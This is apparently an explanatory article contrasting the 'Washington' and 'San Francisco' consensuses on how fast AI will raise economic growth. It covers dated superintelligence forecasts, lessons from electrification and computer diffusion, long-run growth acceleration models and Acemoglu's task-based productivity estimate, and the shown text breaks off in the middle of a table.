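# The Washington Consensus and the San Francisco Consensus on how fast AI will change the economy

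## The two camps and what they disagree about

The Washington Consensus and the San Francisco Consensus are two views of how soon, and how much, artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. Most economists at central banks, budget offices, investment banks and think tanks hold the Washington view. They think AI is an important technology, like electricity and the computer, and expect the gains to come gradually, with the American economy still growing at about 2% a year. Many of the people who build AI hold the San Francisco view. They expect machines more capable than any human within a few years, and a transformed world soon afterwards. On this view, American growth could reach 20 or 30% a year.

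### Where the names come from

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, introduced the phrase "San Francisco Consensus" in April 2025 at a technology policy conference in Washington, DC. *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (RealClearBooks, 2026) reports that he told an audience of 600 that people in the industry expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI, within three to five years. The phrase was partly a joke, and Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control* reports that Schmidt used it for things that only people living in San Francisco believe. One such belief was that superintelligence, AI smarter than all humans put together, would arrive within six years "just based on scaling".

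By December 2025 the joke had become the title of an essay. It appeared in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection on the economics of advanced AI. Schmidt, in *The San Francisco Consensus*, attributes three premises to most of the people leading AI development:

1. Scaling laws, the regularities by which bigger models make fewer errors, will keep driving rapid progress.
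2. Superintelligence is two to five years away.
3. Advanced AI will bring humanity unprecedented benefits.

Only the second premise gives a date, and none gives a growth rate. The economic claim appears in what Schmidt describes as hockey-stick graphs, on which science, profits and human progress all bend upward. The premises don't specify how a superintelligence would increase economic output, or how quickly.

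Schmidt also warns that a belief can be popular without being true. He compares the San Francisco view with the Keynesian consensus after the Second World War and the free-market one that followed, each a mixture of observable truth and ideology, and recalls how wrong Silicon Valley was about the internet's social effects. Some prominent researchers in the Valley doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI. Schmidt adds that Europeans tend to be more sceptical and that China has put more effort into using AI than into surpassing humans with it.

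The cautious side got its name later, in July 2026, when James Pethokoukis, a policy analyst at a Washington think tank, called it the "Acela Corridor Consensus", after the express train that links Washington, New York and Boston. *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (Pethokoukis, 2026) lists its typical members as economists at JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, at the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office, and at think tanks such as Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute. They think generative AI is almost certainly the next stage of the computing revolution, but see no strong evidence that it is, or soon will be, a break in history. Pethokoukis counts himself in this camp and regularly looks for evidence that it is too cautious.

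"Washington Consensus" is a looser label for the same people, and it has no clear author. It can also mislead, because the phrase has been used for other views. In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, described a "New Washington Consensus" among national-security officials who believed nearly the opposite, that AGI was just around the corner and that the first country to reach it would probably win. The economist John Williamson coined the original phrase in 1989 for a set of economic policies in Latin America, as Project Syndicate's *Still Haunted by the Washington Consensus* recounts.

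Other writers describe much the same division in different terms. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) contrasts "transformationalists" with "skeptics" and treats their disagreement as a philosophical one about how technology changes societies. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is "normal". He borrows the word from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies did.

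### What the economic terms mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. Real GDP is the same quantity with price changes taken out, and "growth" almost always means growth of real GDP. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is harder to see, because economists get it by subtraction. They start from the growth of output and take away what extra labour and extra capital (machines, buildings, software) can account for:

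TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours)

Suppose output grows by 2.4%, capital by 3% and hours by 0.6%, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for 0.4, which leaves 1 percentage point for TFP. Labour productivity grows by about 1.8%. The difference between TFP and labour productivity matters for AI because building a data centre domestically adds to GDP and to capital immediately, whether or not anyone uses it productively. TFP rises only when firms get more out of the labour and capital they have.

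A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the industries using it. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes its definition from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who called the last property "innovational complementarities". When the technology improves, research in the industries using it becomes more productive too. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the reorganisation they need to benefit from it. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), past general-purpose technologies brought broad benefits only after years of investment in skills, management and institutions.

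A technology can make a country permanently richer without making it grow permanently faster. Baily, Byrne and colleagues use the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). Productivity growth rose while people were installing light bulbs and fell back once everyone had them, though output per hour stayed higher than before. They use the dynamo and the microscope as examples of inventions with a longer-lasting effect on growth. They conclude that generative AI resembles both, because it is a general-purpose technology like the dynamo and, like the microscope, a tool for making further discoveries. They leave open how large its effect on productivity will be and how soon it will come.

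Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The Digitalist Papers*, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length, adds that this change would happen much faster and that such systems would surpass the most capable humans across multiple fields. AI could meet the technical part of this definition years before it meets the economic part.

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, or very roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate when growth is slow.

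| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 |
| 10% | about 7 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | just under 4 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | under 3 years | 13.8 |

An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 10%, roughly China's pace during its three decades of catching up with richer countries, it doubles in about seven. No large economy has sustained 30% growth, which would bring an economy to nearly fourteen times its current size in ten years.

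### The claims, in a form that could turn out wrong

Schmidt has reported San Francisco's expectations several times, so it is possible to put calendar dates on them. Besides the April talk and the December essay, he reported them in a speech in Paris, which Sadki describes in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, and in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.

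| When | What San Francisco expects, according to Schmidt | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence within six years | by 2031 |
| July 2025 | A changed world in two to six years, three on average | 2027 to 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence in two to five years | late 2027 to late 2030 |
| March 2026 | Superintelligence in two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

The latest date in the range of these forecasts for human-level AI has so far moved earlier, from 2031 to 2029, although such forecasts have a reputation for always being a fixed number of years off. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

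The argument for the short dates depends on AI doing AI research. In the March interview, Schmidt imagines a company with a thousand excellent researchers that builds an AI able to do their job. The company can run as many copies as it has electricity for, perhaps a million. Because AI research has clear test scores, the copies can tell when they have made progress. Progress was already fast with a thousand people, so a million more workers would make it much faster. Schmidt calls this recursive self-improvement, and said in March that it was "not happening yet". By November, Croxton was saying that AI was already speeding up research and that a runaway loop was possible. But the million-copies argument requires AI that can replace researchers, which is a stronger claim than AI speeding up their work.

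Schmidt reports this consensus more than he believes in it. In Paris, he said superintelligence would take a decade. Later that summer, as Farrell notes, Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that nobody knew how soon AGI could come, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was getting in the way of using the AI that already existed.

Committed supporters of the San Francisco Consensus have made more specific predictions. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields in one to two years, or by January 2028 at the latest, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in a 2025 forecast that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, put a system with all human cognitive abilities three to five years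 away. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. (The year in the title was the single most likely one for AGI when they published, but their median dates were later.) In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the San Francisco view to the other camp in a lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok, where he told economists, bankers and policymakers to expect significant, rapid change (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*).

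The growth forecast comes from *The Economist*, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes in a 2025 post. It reports that Silicon Valley's evangelists believe AGI will soon lift annual GDP growth to 20–30% or more. Combined with the dates, the San Francisco claim is roughly that superintelligence will arrive by about 2031 and that growth will reach at least 20% a year soon after. The decade in *AI 2027* sets an outer limit of 2035 for that growth. If AI has not raised growth in any large economy to even 10% by 2035, the economic half of the claim will have failed, regardless of what AI can do by then.

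Nobody has written the Washington claim down as a single forecast either. It starts from the steadiness of American growth, which the Living Library describes as a trend of just under 2% a year that has held for more than a century, through two world wars and the Depression. The Living Library also describes an economic consensus that AI might matter no more than electricity, the internal combustion engine or the computer. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a model by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over fourteen years, 4% comes to a little under 0.3 percentage points a year, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to about 30.

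A fair summary of the cautious claim is that American growth will average between 2 and 3% a year through 2035, with AI adding less than one percentage point. Average growth of 3.5% over the decade would count against that claim, and 10% would refute it. Both camps would be wrong if growth fell anywhere between 3.5% and 20%, which is a very wide range.

### People who fit neither camp

Marc Andreessen rejects the economics of the San Francisco Consensus, even though he is a Silicon Valley venture capitalist. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that, at a San Francisco Fed conference in November 2026, he predicted that AI's economic impact would disappoint both utopians and doomers. Technology and media change quickly, he argued, but health care, education and housing, which take up much of what Americans spend, "are not legally allowed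 to have rapid change", so growth could stagnate however good AI becomes. The head of a large hospital system told the same conference that AI note-taking was saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This shows that AI is getting into a protected industry, but the time saved adds to output only if doctors use it to treat more people or treat them better.

Jones is even harder to classify. He co-wrote the model with the 4% figure, but he is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic and sits with Andreessen on the Federal Reserve's task force on jobs and productivity. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist well known for doubting that AI will do much for productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that it would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. These views are compatible, because a machine can replace a worker while being only slightly cheaper, but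 displacing that many jobs would not be business as usual.

Other economists have moved some way towards the San Francisco Consensus. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, take seriously the prospect of AI that matches human thinking in virtually every domain within a decade. In July 2026 more than 200 economists supported an open letter that said AI might become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, counts 16 Nobel laureates among the backers. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Both camps can accept a claim about what may happen, but the letter makes it hard to say that the economists have simply failed to notice the technology.

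### Two questions inside the dispute

Andreessen's position makes sense only if one separates how fast AI improves from how much a given improvement changes the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats these as distinct dimensions for the same reason: a person can expect AGI very soon and still expect it to spread slowly. Pethokoukis also separates them. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), a response to the sequel to *AI 2027*, he complains that the sequel's economic argument is poor even for a reader who accepts the technological one.

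At the November conference, Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%. That is a spectacular answer to the first question, but the answer to the second can be much more modest. Suppose that writing software made up 2% of all costs in the economy (an invented figure). Cutting those costs by 80% would save 1.6% of the total, once. For the economy to grow 20% every year, similar savings would have to keep happening in nearly every other kind of work, or cheaper software would have to speed up invention itself. Economists who spoke at the conference said the obstacle was inside companies. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) sums up their view in its title and describes AI use so far as "wide but shallow".

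The San Francisco Consensus depends on favourable answers to both questions, so one unfavourable answer is enough for the Washington Consensus to hold. If each favourable answer were 80% likely and the two were independent, the chance of getting both would be only 64%. But they are probably not independent. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of the slow work of diffusion itself, such as rewriting a firm's old software or redesigning its procedures, and then the answer to the second question would depend on the answer to the first. The camps' deepest disagreement is perhaps over how much AI could speed up diffusion in this way. It could most plausibly overcome obstacles that consist of work somebody has to do, and least plausibly the kind Andreessen describes, because a legislature would still have to allow an AI to do a doctor's job even if it were capable of doing it.

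## How slowly earlier technologies spread

The case for slow diffusion rests mostly on the electric motor. Factories in the United States began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Economists who expect gradual gains from AI now cite the same history. They argue that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms have reorganised around it. That took decades for electricity and for computers, so they expect it will probably take decades for AI.

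### Electricity and the factory

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) give figures showing how long electricity then took to displace steam and water power in American manufacturing.

| Year | Electricity's share of factory power |
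|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity. Only 3% had electric light at the turn of the twentieth century, although the light bulb was already two decades old (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

The layout of factories helps explain the delay. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the consequences. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when another arrangement would have suited the work better. All the shafts and belts ran from morning until night, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft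 broke, a room or the entire factory stopped.

The first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, connected it to the same shafts and changed little else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but work inside the building went on as before. Cheaper power alone could not save much, because energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs.

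Manufacturers then tried giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and finally gave each machine its own motor. This last arrangement, called unit drive, made the shafts unnecessary, so engineers could put machines in the order in which materials passed through them. Buildings could be single-storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to support heavy shafting. A manager could stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest. Moving materials had taken up more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout saved far more than a better engine did.

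But the better layout usually needed a new building. David and Wright say adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because owners could not profitably replace old plants that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory for each industry, and few had done so by 1900.

When the gains from electricity came, they were large in manufacturing. Total factor productivity (TFP) in the sector had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. For the whole private economy, however, TFP rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. Under the San Francisco Consensus, output would grow ten times as fast as that. Electricity, the standard example, therefore bears on the size of the gains as well as their timing, because growth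 across the whole economy in its best decade was good but not unprecedented.

Electrification was only one reason manufacturing productivity grew in the 1920s. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, cites estimates that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's TFP growth in manufacturing. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier, so employers had a new reason to economise on labour and keep experienced workers. Henry Ford's assembly line was also spreading.

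Damron collected reports on individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, because national totals can't show whether electricity made factories more productive or whether productive factories were more likely to adopt it. The data follow 714 cotton mills over time, so each mill can be compared with its own earlier record. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. Extra capital and energy, better products and night shifts each explain little of the rise in output per worker, so reorganisation is a plausible explanation, though the reports do not record factory layouts.

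The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, so even in this slow case, most of the switch took only about twenty years once it had properly started. Mills with water power were less likely to switch than mills with steam, probably because they had more money sunk in their old equipment. Partnerships and individual owners were less likely to switch than corporations, which could raise capital more easily. Mills within about 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to switch, because the grid did not yet reach further.

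### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. David answered in 1990 that it was too soon to expect the gains to appear in the statistics. The microprocessor was then about twenty years old. The light bulb was about the same age in 1900, when electric motors supplied about 5% of factory power.

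Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 definition of a general-purpose technology fits this explanation. They describe most such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions", in a passage quoted by David and Wright. Electric motors made better factories possible, but other people had to invent those factories, and the makers of motors could not control how quickly they did so.

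Offices went through a similar stage with personal computers. David describes companies that bought them and used them as terminals for the old mainframe, much as mill owners had attached motors to old line shafts. Firms started with the uses that fitted most easily into their existing organisation. Word processors made letters look better, but they also created new work, such as maintaining file servers and enforcing company style sheets. American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996.

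Productivity growth then sped up. Mary Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and was a young economist there in the 1990s, remembers visiting firms that were redesigning production around computers before the national figures showed any benefit. Her speech *The AI Moment?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) treats this as a repeat of the pattern with electricity. David seemed to have been right, although the boom faded in the following decade and never brought growth close to 10%.

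David was more careful with the analogy than some of the people who borrowed it. He thought it showed why disappointment with computers in 1990 was premature, but not that a boom must come, or when. Simple algebra shows that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it is more than halfway diffused, and American factories passed that point in electrification at about the time of the 1920s surge. But he warned that such numerical matches are more likely than not to be coincidences, and that how fast computers spread would depend on decisions nobody had yet made.

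### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may only reflect how productivity is measured. Retraining staff or redesigning procedures is an investment, just as buying a machine is, but statisticians count the machine as output and mostly miss the retraining and redesign. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this makes measured productivity too low while firms are making these investments and too high later, when the investments pay off. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

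Suppose that 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology instead. Their work is worth as much as the goods they would have made, so by the end of year 3 the economy owns know-how worth 20 units. From year 4 everyone is back at work, and the know-how yields 6 extra units a year. (All these numbers are invented.)

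| Year | Workers making goods | Output the statistics count | Output including know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 106 | 106 |

Official productivity falls by 10% in year 2 and jumps by 18% in year 4. Actual productivity never fell, and the later gain was 6%. That 6% is the return on two years of earlier work, but because statisticians never counted the know-how as capital, they record the gain as unexplained TFP growth.

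Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software, the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 is 15.9% higher than the official figure. If that gap had built up evenly over thirty years, it would have added about half a percentage point to growth each year, which is large compared with trend growth of 2% but very small compared with growth of 20%.

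Both camps can use the J-curve to explain away weak productivity figures, which is a reason to be a bit suspicious of it. In year 3, the official figures would look the same for an economy that is about to benefit as for one that has wasted a tenth of its labour on a technology that doesn't work. Telling the two apart requires looking inside firms or waiting.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

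Electricity and computers are only two cases, and economists may have picked them because they fit their argument. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

This number is an average adoption lag, roughly the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the curve of a technology's use over time, which tends to climb steeply at first and then more gently. The average includes many poor countries that waited a long time for railways and telephones. It does not measure how long a technology takes to spread within a country after it arrives, or how long output takes to respond. The United States had a very short adoption lag for electricity, but its factories still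 took forty years to make good use of it.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the exercise to 31 technologies, including several recent ones. The average lag across all 31 is 41 years, but it varies greatly from one technology to another.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
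| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have clearly shortened. Across the sample, when one technology was invented about sixty years later than another, it reached countries in roughly half the time. In a draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that this trend ran through the entire two centuries, so it began long before computers. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito add in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries caught up with one another three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

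The very short lags at the bottom of the table deserve less weight. The only technologies in the sample from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and the data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Solar power and electric cars are fairly recent too, but their lags are longer because they had to become cheap and required a great deal of physical equipment. The lags also depend on the starting dates chosen, which for solar power is a laboratory cell in 1954 and for 4G is a commercial launch.

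The date a technology reaches a country has also become a worse predictor of how much it is used there. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that new technologies had been reaching poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but that those countries had fallen further behind rich ones in how much they used them. AI could follow a similar pattern among firms, with nearly all of them having access within a few years but only a minority changing how they work.

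### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applied this history to AI and gave the debate the word "normal". They use the word to mean that AI's effects will unfold over decades, and that people and institutions will decide much of how it turns out. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

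Their argument depends on distinguishing four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as a better kind of language model. Innovation turns the method into products for particular uses. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which adoption spreads and jobs, procedures and laws adjust. Each stage moves at its own pace, so a model's brilliant test results are evidence of progress in invention but don't show how soon hospitals will run differently.

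Technologies spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool was therefore partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection, which made it look better in testing than it was in use. Errors like this are hard to find in a complicated model, so hospitals have good reason to move slowly and regulators have good reason to require it. Self-driving cars also needed years on real roads, because developers could not safely learn from crashes at full speed.

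This argument is persuasive for medicine and driving, but less so for the many jobs in which mistakes do little harm. A company can let an AI write advertisements or internal software without asking a regulator. The stages may also be less separate for AI than they were for electricity, because a user can give a general-purpose model a new task in plain English, which removes some of the product development that used to come between invention and use. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that most of the work lies in making a product reliable enough to depend on, and that claim is hard to settle without looking at how firms use AI.

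### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Even if AI spreads slowly, its effect on growth depends on what kind of invention it is. Baily and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Board, class generative AI with both the dynamo and the microscope. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they explain how these differ from the light bulb in their effect on the level of productivity an economy is heading towards.

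An invention such as the light bulb raises the level of productivity once. Suppose that an invention makes an economy 10% more productive when everyone has it. It adds about half a percentage point to annual growth if it takes twenty years to spread, or nearly two points if it takes five. Once it has spread, it adds nothing more to growth. Faster diffusion therefore raises growth by more for a shorter time, but the total gain is the same.

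A technology like the dynamo keeps raising the level of productivity because people keep finding new uses for it while the technology itself improves. This produces a series of overlapping increases in growth, which can continue for decades. A technology like the microscope can raise the growth rate for as long as the improvement in research lasts. Baily and colleagues caution that generative AI's contribution to growth will depend on how fast the economy reaches the new level of productivity, and that integrating a revolutionary technology has historically been slow.

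They also point out that the trend of about 2% a year already includes the effects of earlier information technology. As the contribution of older inventions fades, a new one that is equally good would only keep growth at 2%. AI has to be better than those earlier technologies, or spread faster, to raise growth above the trend. The case that it could raise growth far more rests mainly on the comparison with the microscope and on how much of research AI can do.

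### Where the analogy fits AI badly

In the 1990s, critics were already objecting that a new technology, in that case computers, was spreading too fast to be compared with earlier ones. David responded by comparing computers with electric power. From 1899 to 1914, the share of factory power that came from motors driving individual tools and machines grew by 26.2% a year. From 1979 to 1997, computers' share of the services that firms got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year. The prices of electric power and computing had also fallen at broadly similar rates. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, but computers were not obviously spreading faster, and they took decades to affect productivity.

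There is a better case that AI will be different, because some of the obstacles that held up the North Carolina mills are smaller for AI. One was the grid. AI reaches its users over an internet connection and on devices that most of them already own, although the companies providing it still have to build data centres and find electricity for them. Another was access to capital, but a small firm can rent AI by the month without a bank loan. Sunk investment remains a problem, because a company's old software and records, and in a way the habits of its staff, can slow its adoption of AI as line shafts slowed the mills' adoption of electricity.

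AI might depart furthest from the pattern by supplying the missing knowledge of how to reorganise. Electric motors could not design the factories that used them, so a generation of engineers had to learn how, each of them separately. If an AI system can work out how to rearrange an insurance company's claims department, the developer can copy that ability to every other insurer the same week. But firms might not let AI reorganise them, because that means deciding who loses a job or a budget, and managers may resist advice about that from any source.

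In banking, Daly reports that several firms use AI to check documents at the start and end of a loan application without changing the steps in between. This saves time and money, but she compares it to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the same factory floor, as the first electrified mills did. She gave the speech in February 2026, and AI systems have become considerably more capable since then, so her example is weak evidence of what firms will do with current systems.

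Earlier technologies can't be used to date AI's productivity gains, because nobody knows which year to count from, and supporters of either consensus can pick one that suits them. Productivity surged about forty years after Edison's power stations. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would be 2062. But researchers founded AI as a field in 1956, and forty years from then was 1996. Daly counts nearly a century from Michael Faraday's work on electric current, around 1830, to the productivity gains, and begins AI's history in the 1940s and 1950s, so by that count the wait is mostly over.

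### Growth rates that rose for thousands of years

Economic growth looks steady over the last 150 years, at 2% a year, but over the last ten thousand years it appears to have sped up. For most of that longer period, the world economy grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Farming societies grew faster than hunting ones, and industrial societies grew far faster than either.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better ideas produce more food, and until fairly recently more food meant more people. The population's growth rate therefore rises in proportion to the population itself:

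growth rate of population = *a* × population

where *a* is a constant. Ordinary exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and so on, and since 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … never exceeds 2,000, the equation reaches infinity after 2,000 years. No real population can do that, so something has to break the pattern before then.

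Kremer found that world population followed this pattern reasonably well until the twentieth century. His second piece of evidence came from populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By around 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. One would expect this order if larger populations produce more ideas, though climate and the local plants and animals could explain some of it.

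Robin Hanson, another economist, described the same history in 2000 as three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson reasoned that if another such mode appeared, the economy might double in days or weeks, and he thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that this could happen within a century. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Its median path went to infinity in 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that steady growth is less stable than it looks, and that the economy could also collapse, rather than as a forecast.

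The most direct objection is that the pattern has already broken. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, at about 2% a year, and has fallen since, because richer families have had fewer children. More output stopped producing more people, which ended the feedback loop. Supporters of the San Francisco view accept this but argue that AI would restore the loop, since an economy can use extra output to build more computers and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. But then the forecast depends on whether AI can replace researchers, which can't be determined from the historical curve.

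The data are a more awkward problem, because estimates of ancient output combine rough guesses about population with an assumption that most people lived near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that the figures before about 1500 are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. He said they fit about as well with a long period of slow growth followed by one unusual event, the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's version does not require a smooth curve, but it is based on only two transitions.

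Growth has risen far above its previous norm at least once, so the long record counts against treating 2% growth as fixed. It gives much less support to the San Francisco dates. Industrial growth took generations to build up in Britain, and longer to reach most other countries. A comparable change that began with superintelligence around 2030 and raised growth to 20% by 2035 would have to happen more than ten times as fast.

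## Economic models that predict modest gains

Economists who predict modest gains from AI mainly use two methods. The first adds up what AI could save on each task in the economy. Daron Acemoglu did this in 2024 and found that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. The second models the economy as a chain of tasks in which the slowest ones hold back the rest. In the best-known version, by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. Both methods rely heavily on assumptions. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that large-scale use of AI began too recently to have produced much data on output.

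### Adding up the savings

Acemoglu's method rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. According to the theorem, a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of output, which is the rule behind the earlier sum about cheaper software. For AI, the theorem gives:

TFP gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

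Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, takes both numbers from existing studies. The first draft, from April 2024, went roughly like this:

1. AI could do or greatly speed up about 20% of the work in the American economy, measured by value.
2. Within ten years, only 23% of that work will be worth handing to AI, which leaves 4.6% of output.
3. On those tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour is about 57% of the total cost, so the overall saving is 15.4%.
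4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the blogger reminded readers that the 0.71% gain was for the entire decade, and thought 0.71 points a year would have been plausible. Acemoglu lowered the figure to below 0.55% because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for an AI to learn, whereas many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. GDP would rise by somewhat more than TFP because firms would also invest in new equipment.

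All of these inputs describe old technology. In early 2023, when GPT-4 was new, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania rated which tasks AI could speed up. The 27% is an average from two experiments with early language models. The 23% reduces the final estimate by more than three quarters, yet it has the weakest connection to today's AI. It comes from a study of computer vision (systems that interpret images). Companies often had to train a vision system for each job, whereas a language model can take on a new job from written instructions.

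### Larger numbers from the same formula

Anyone who doubts an input can change it and redo the multiplication. Each row in the table below includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Share of output affected | Cost saving | TFP gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's first draft | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.07 |
| Half the exposed work is worth automating | 10% | 15.4% | 0.15 |
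| AI can help with 60% of work | 30% | 15.4% | 0.46 |
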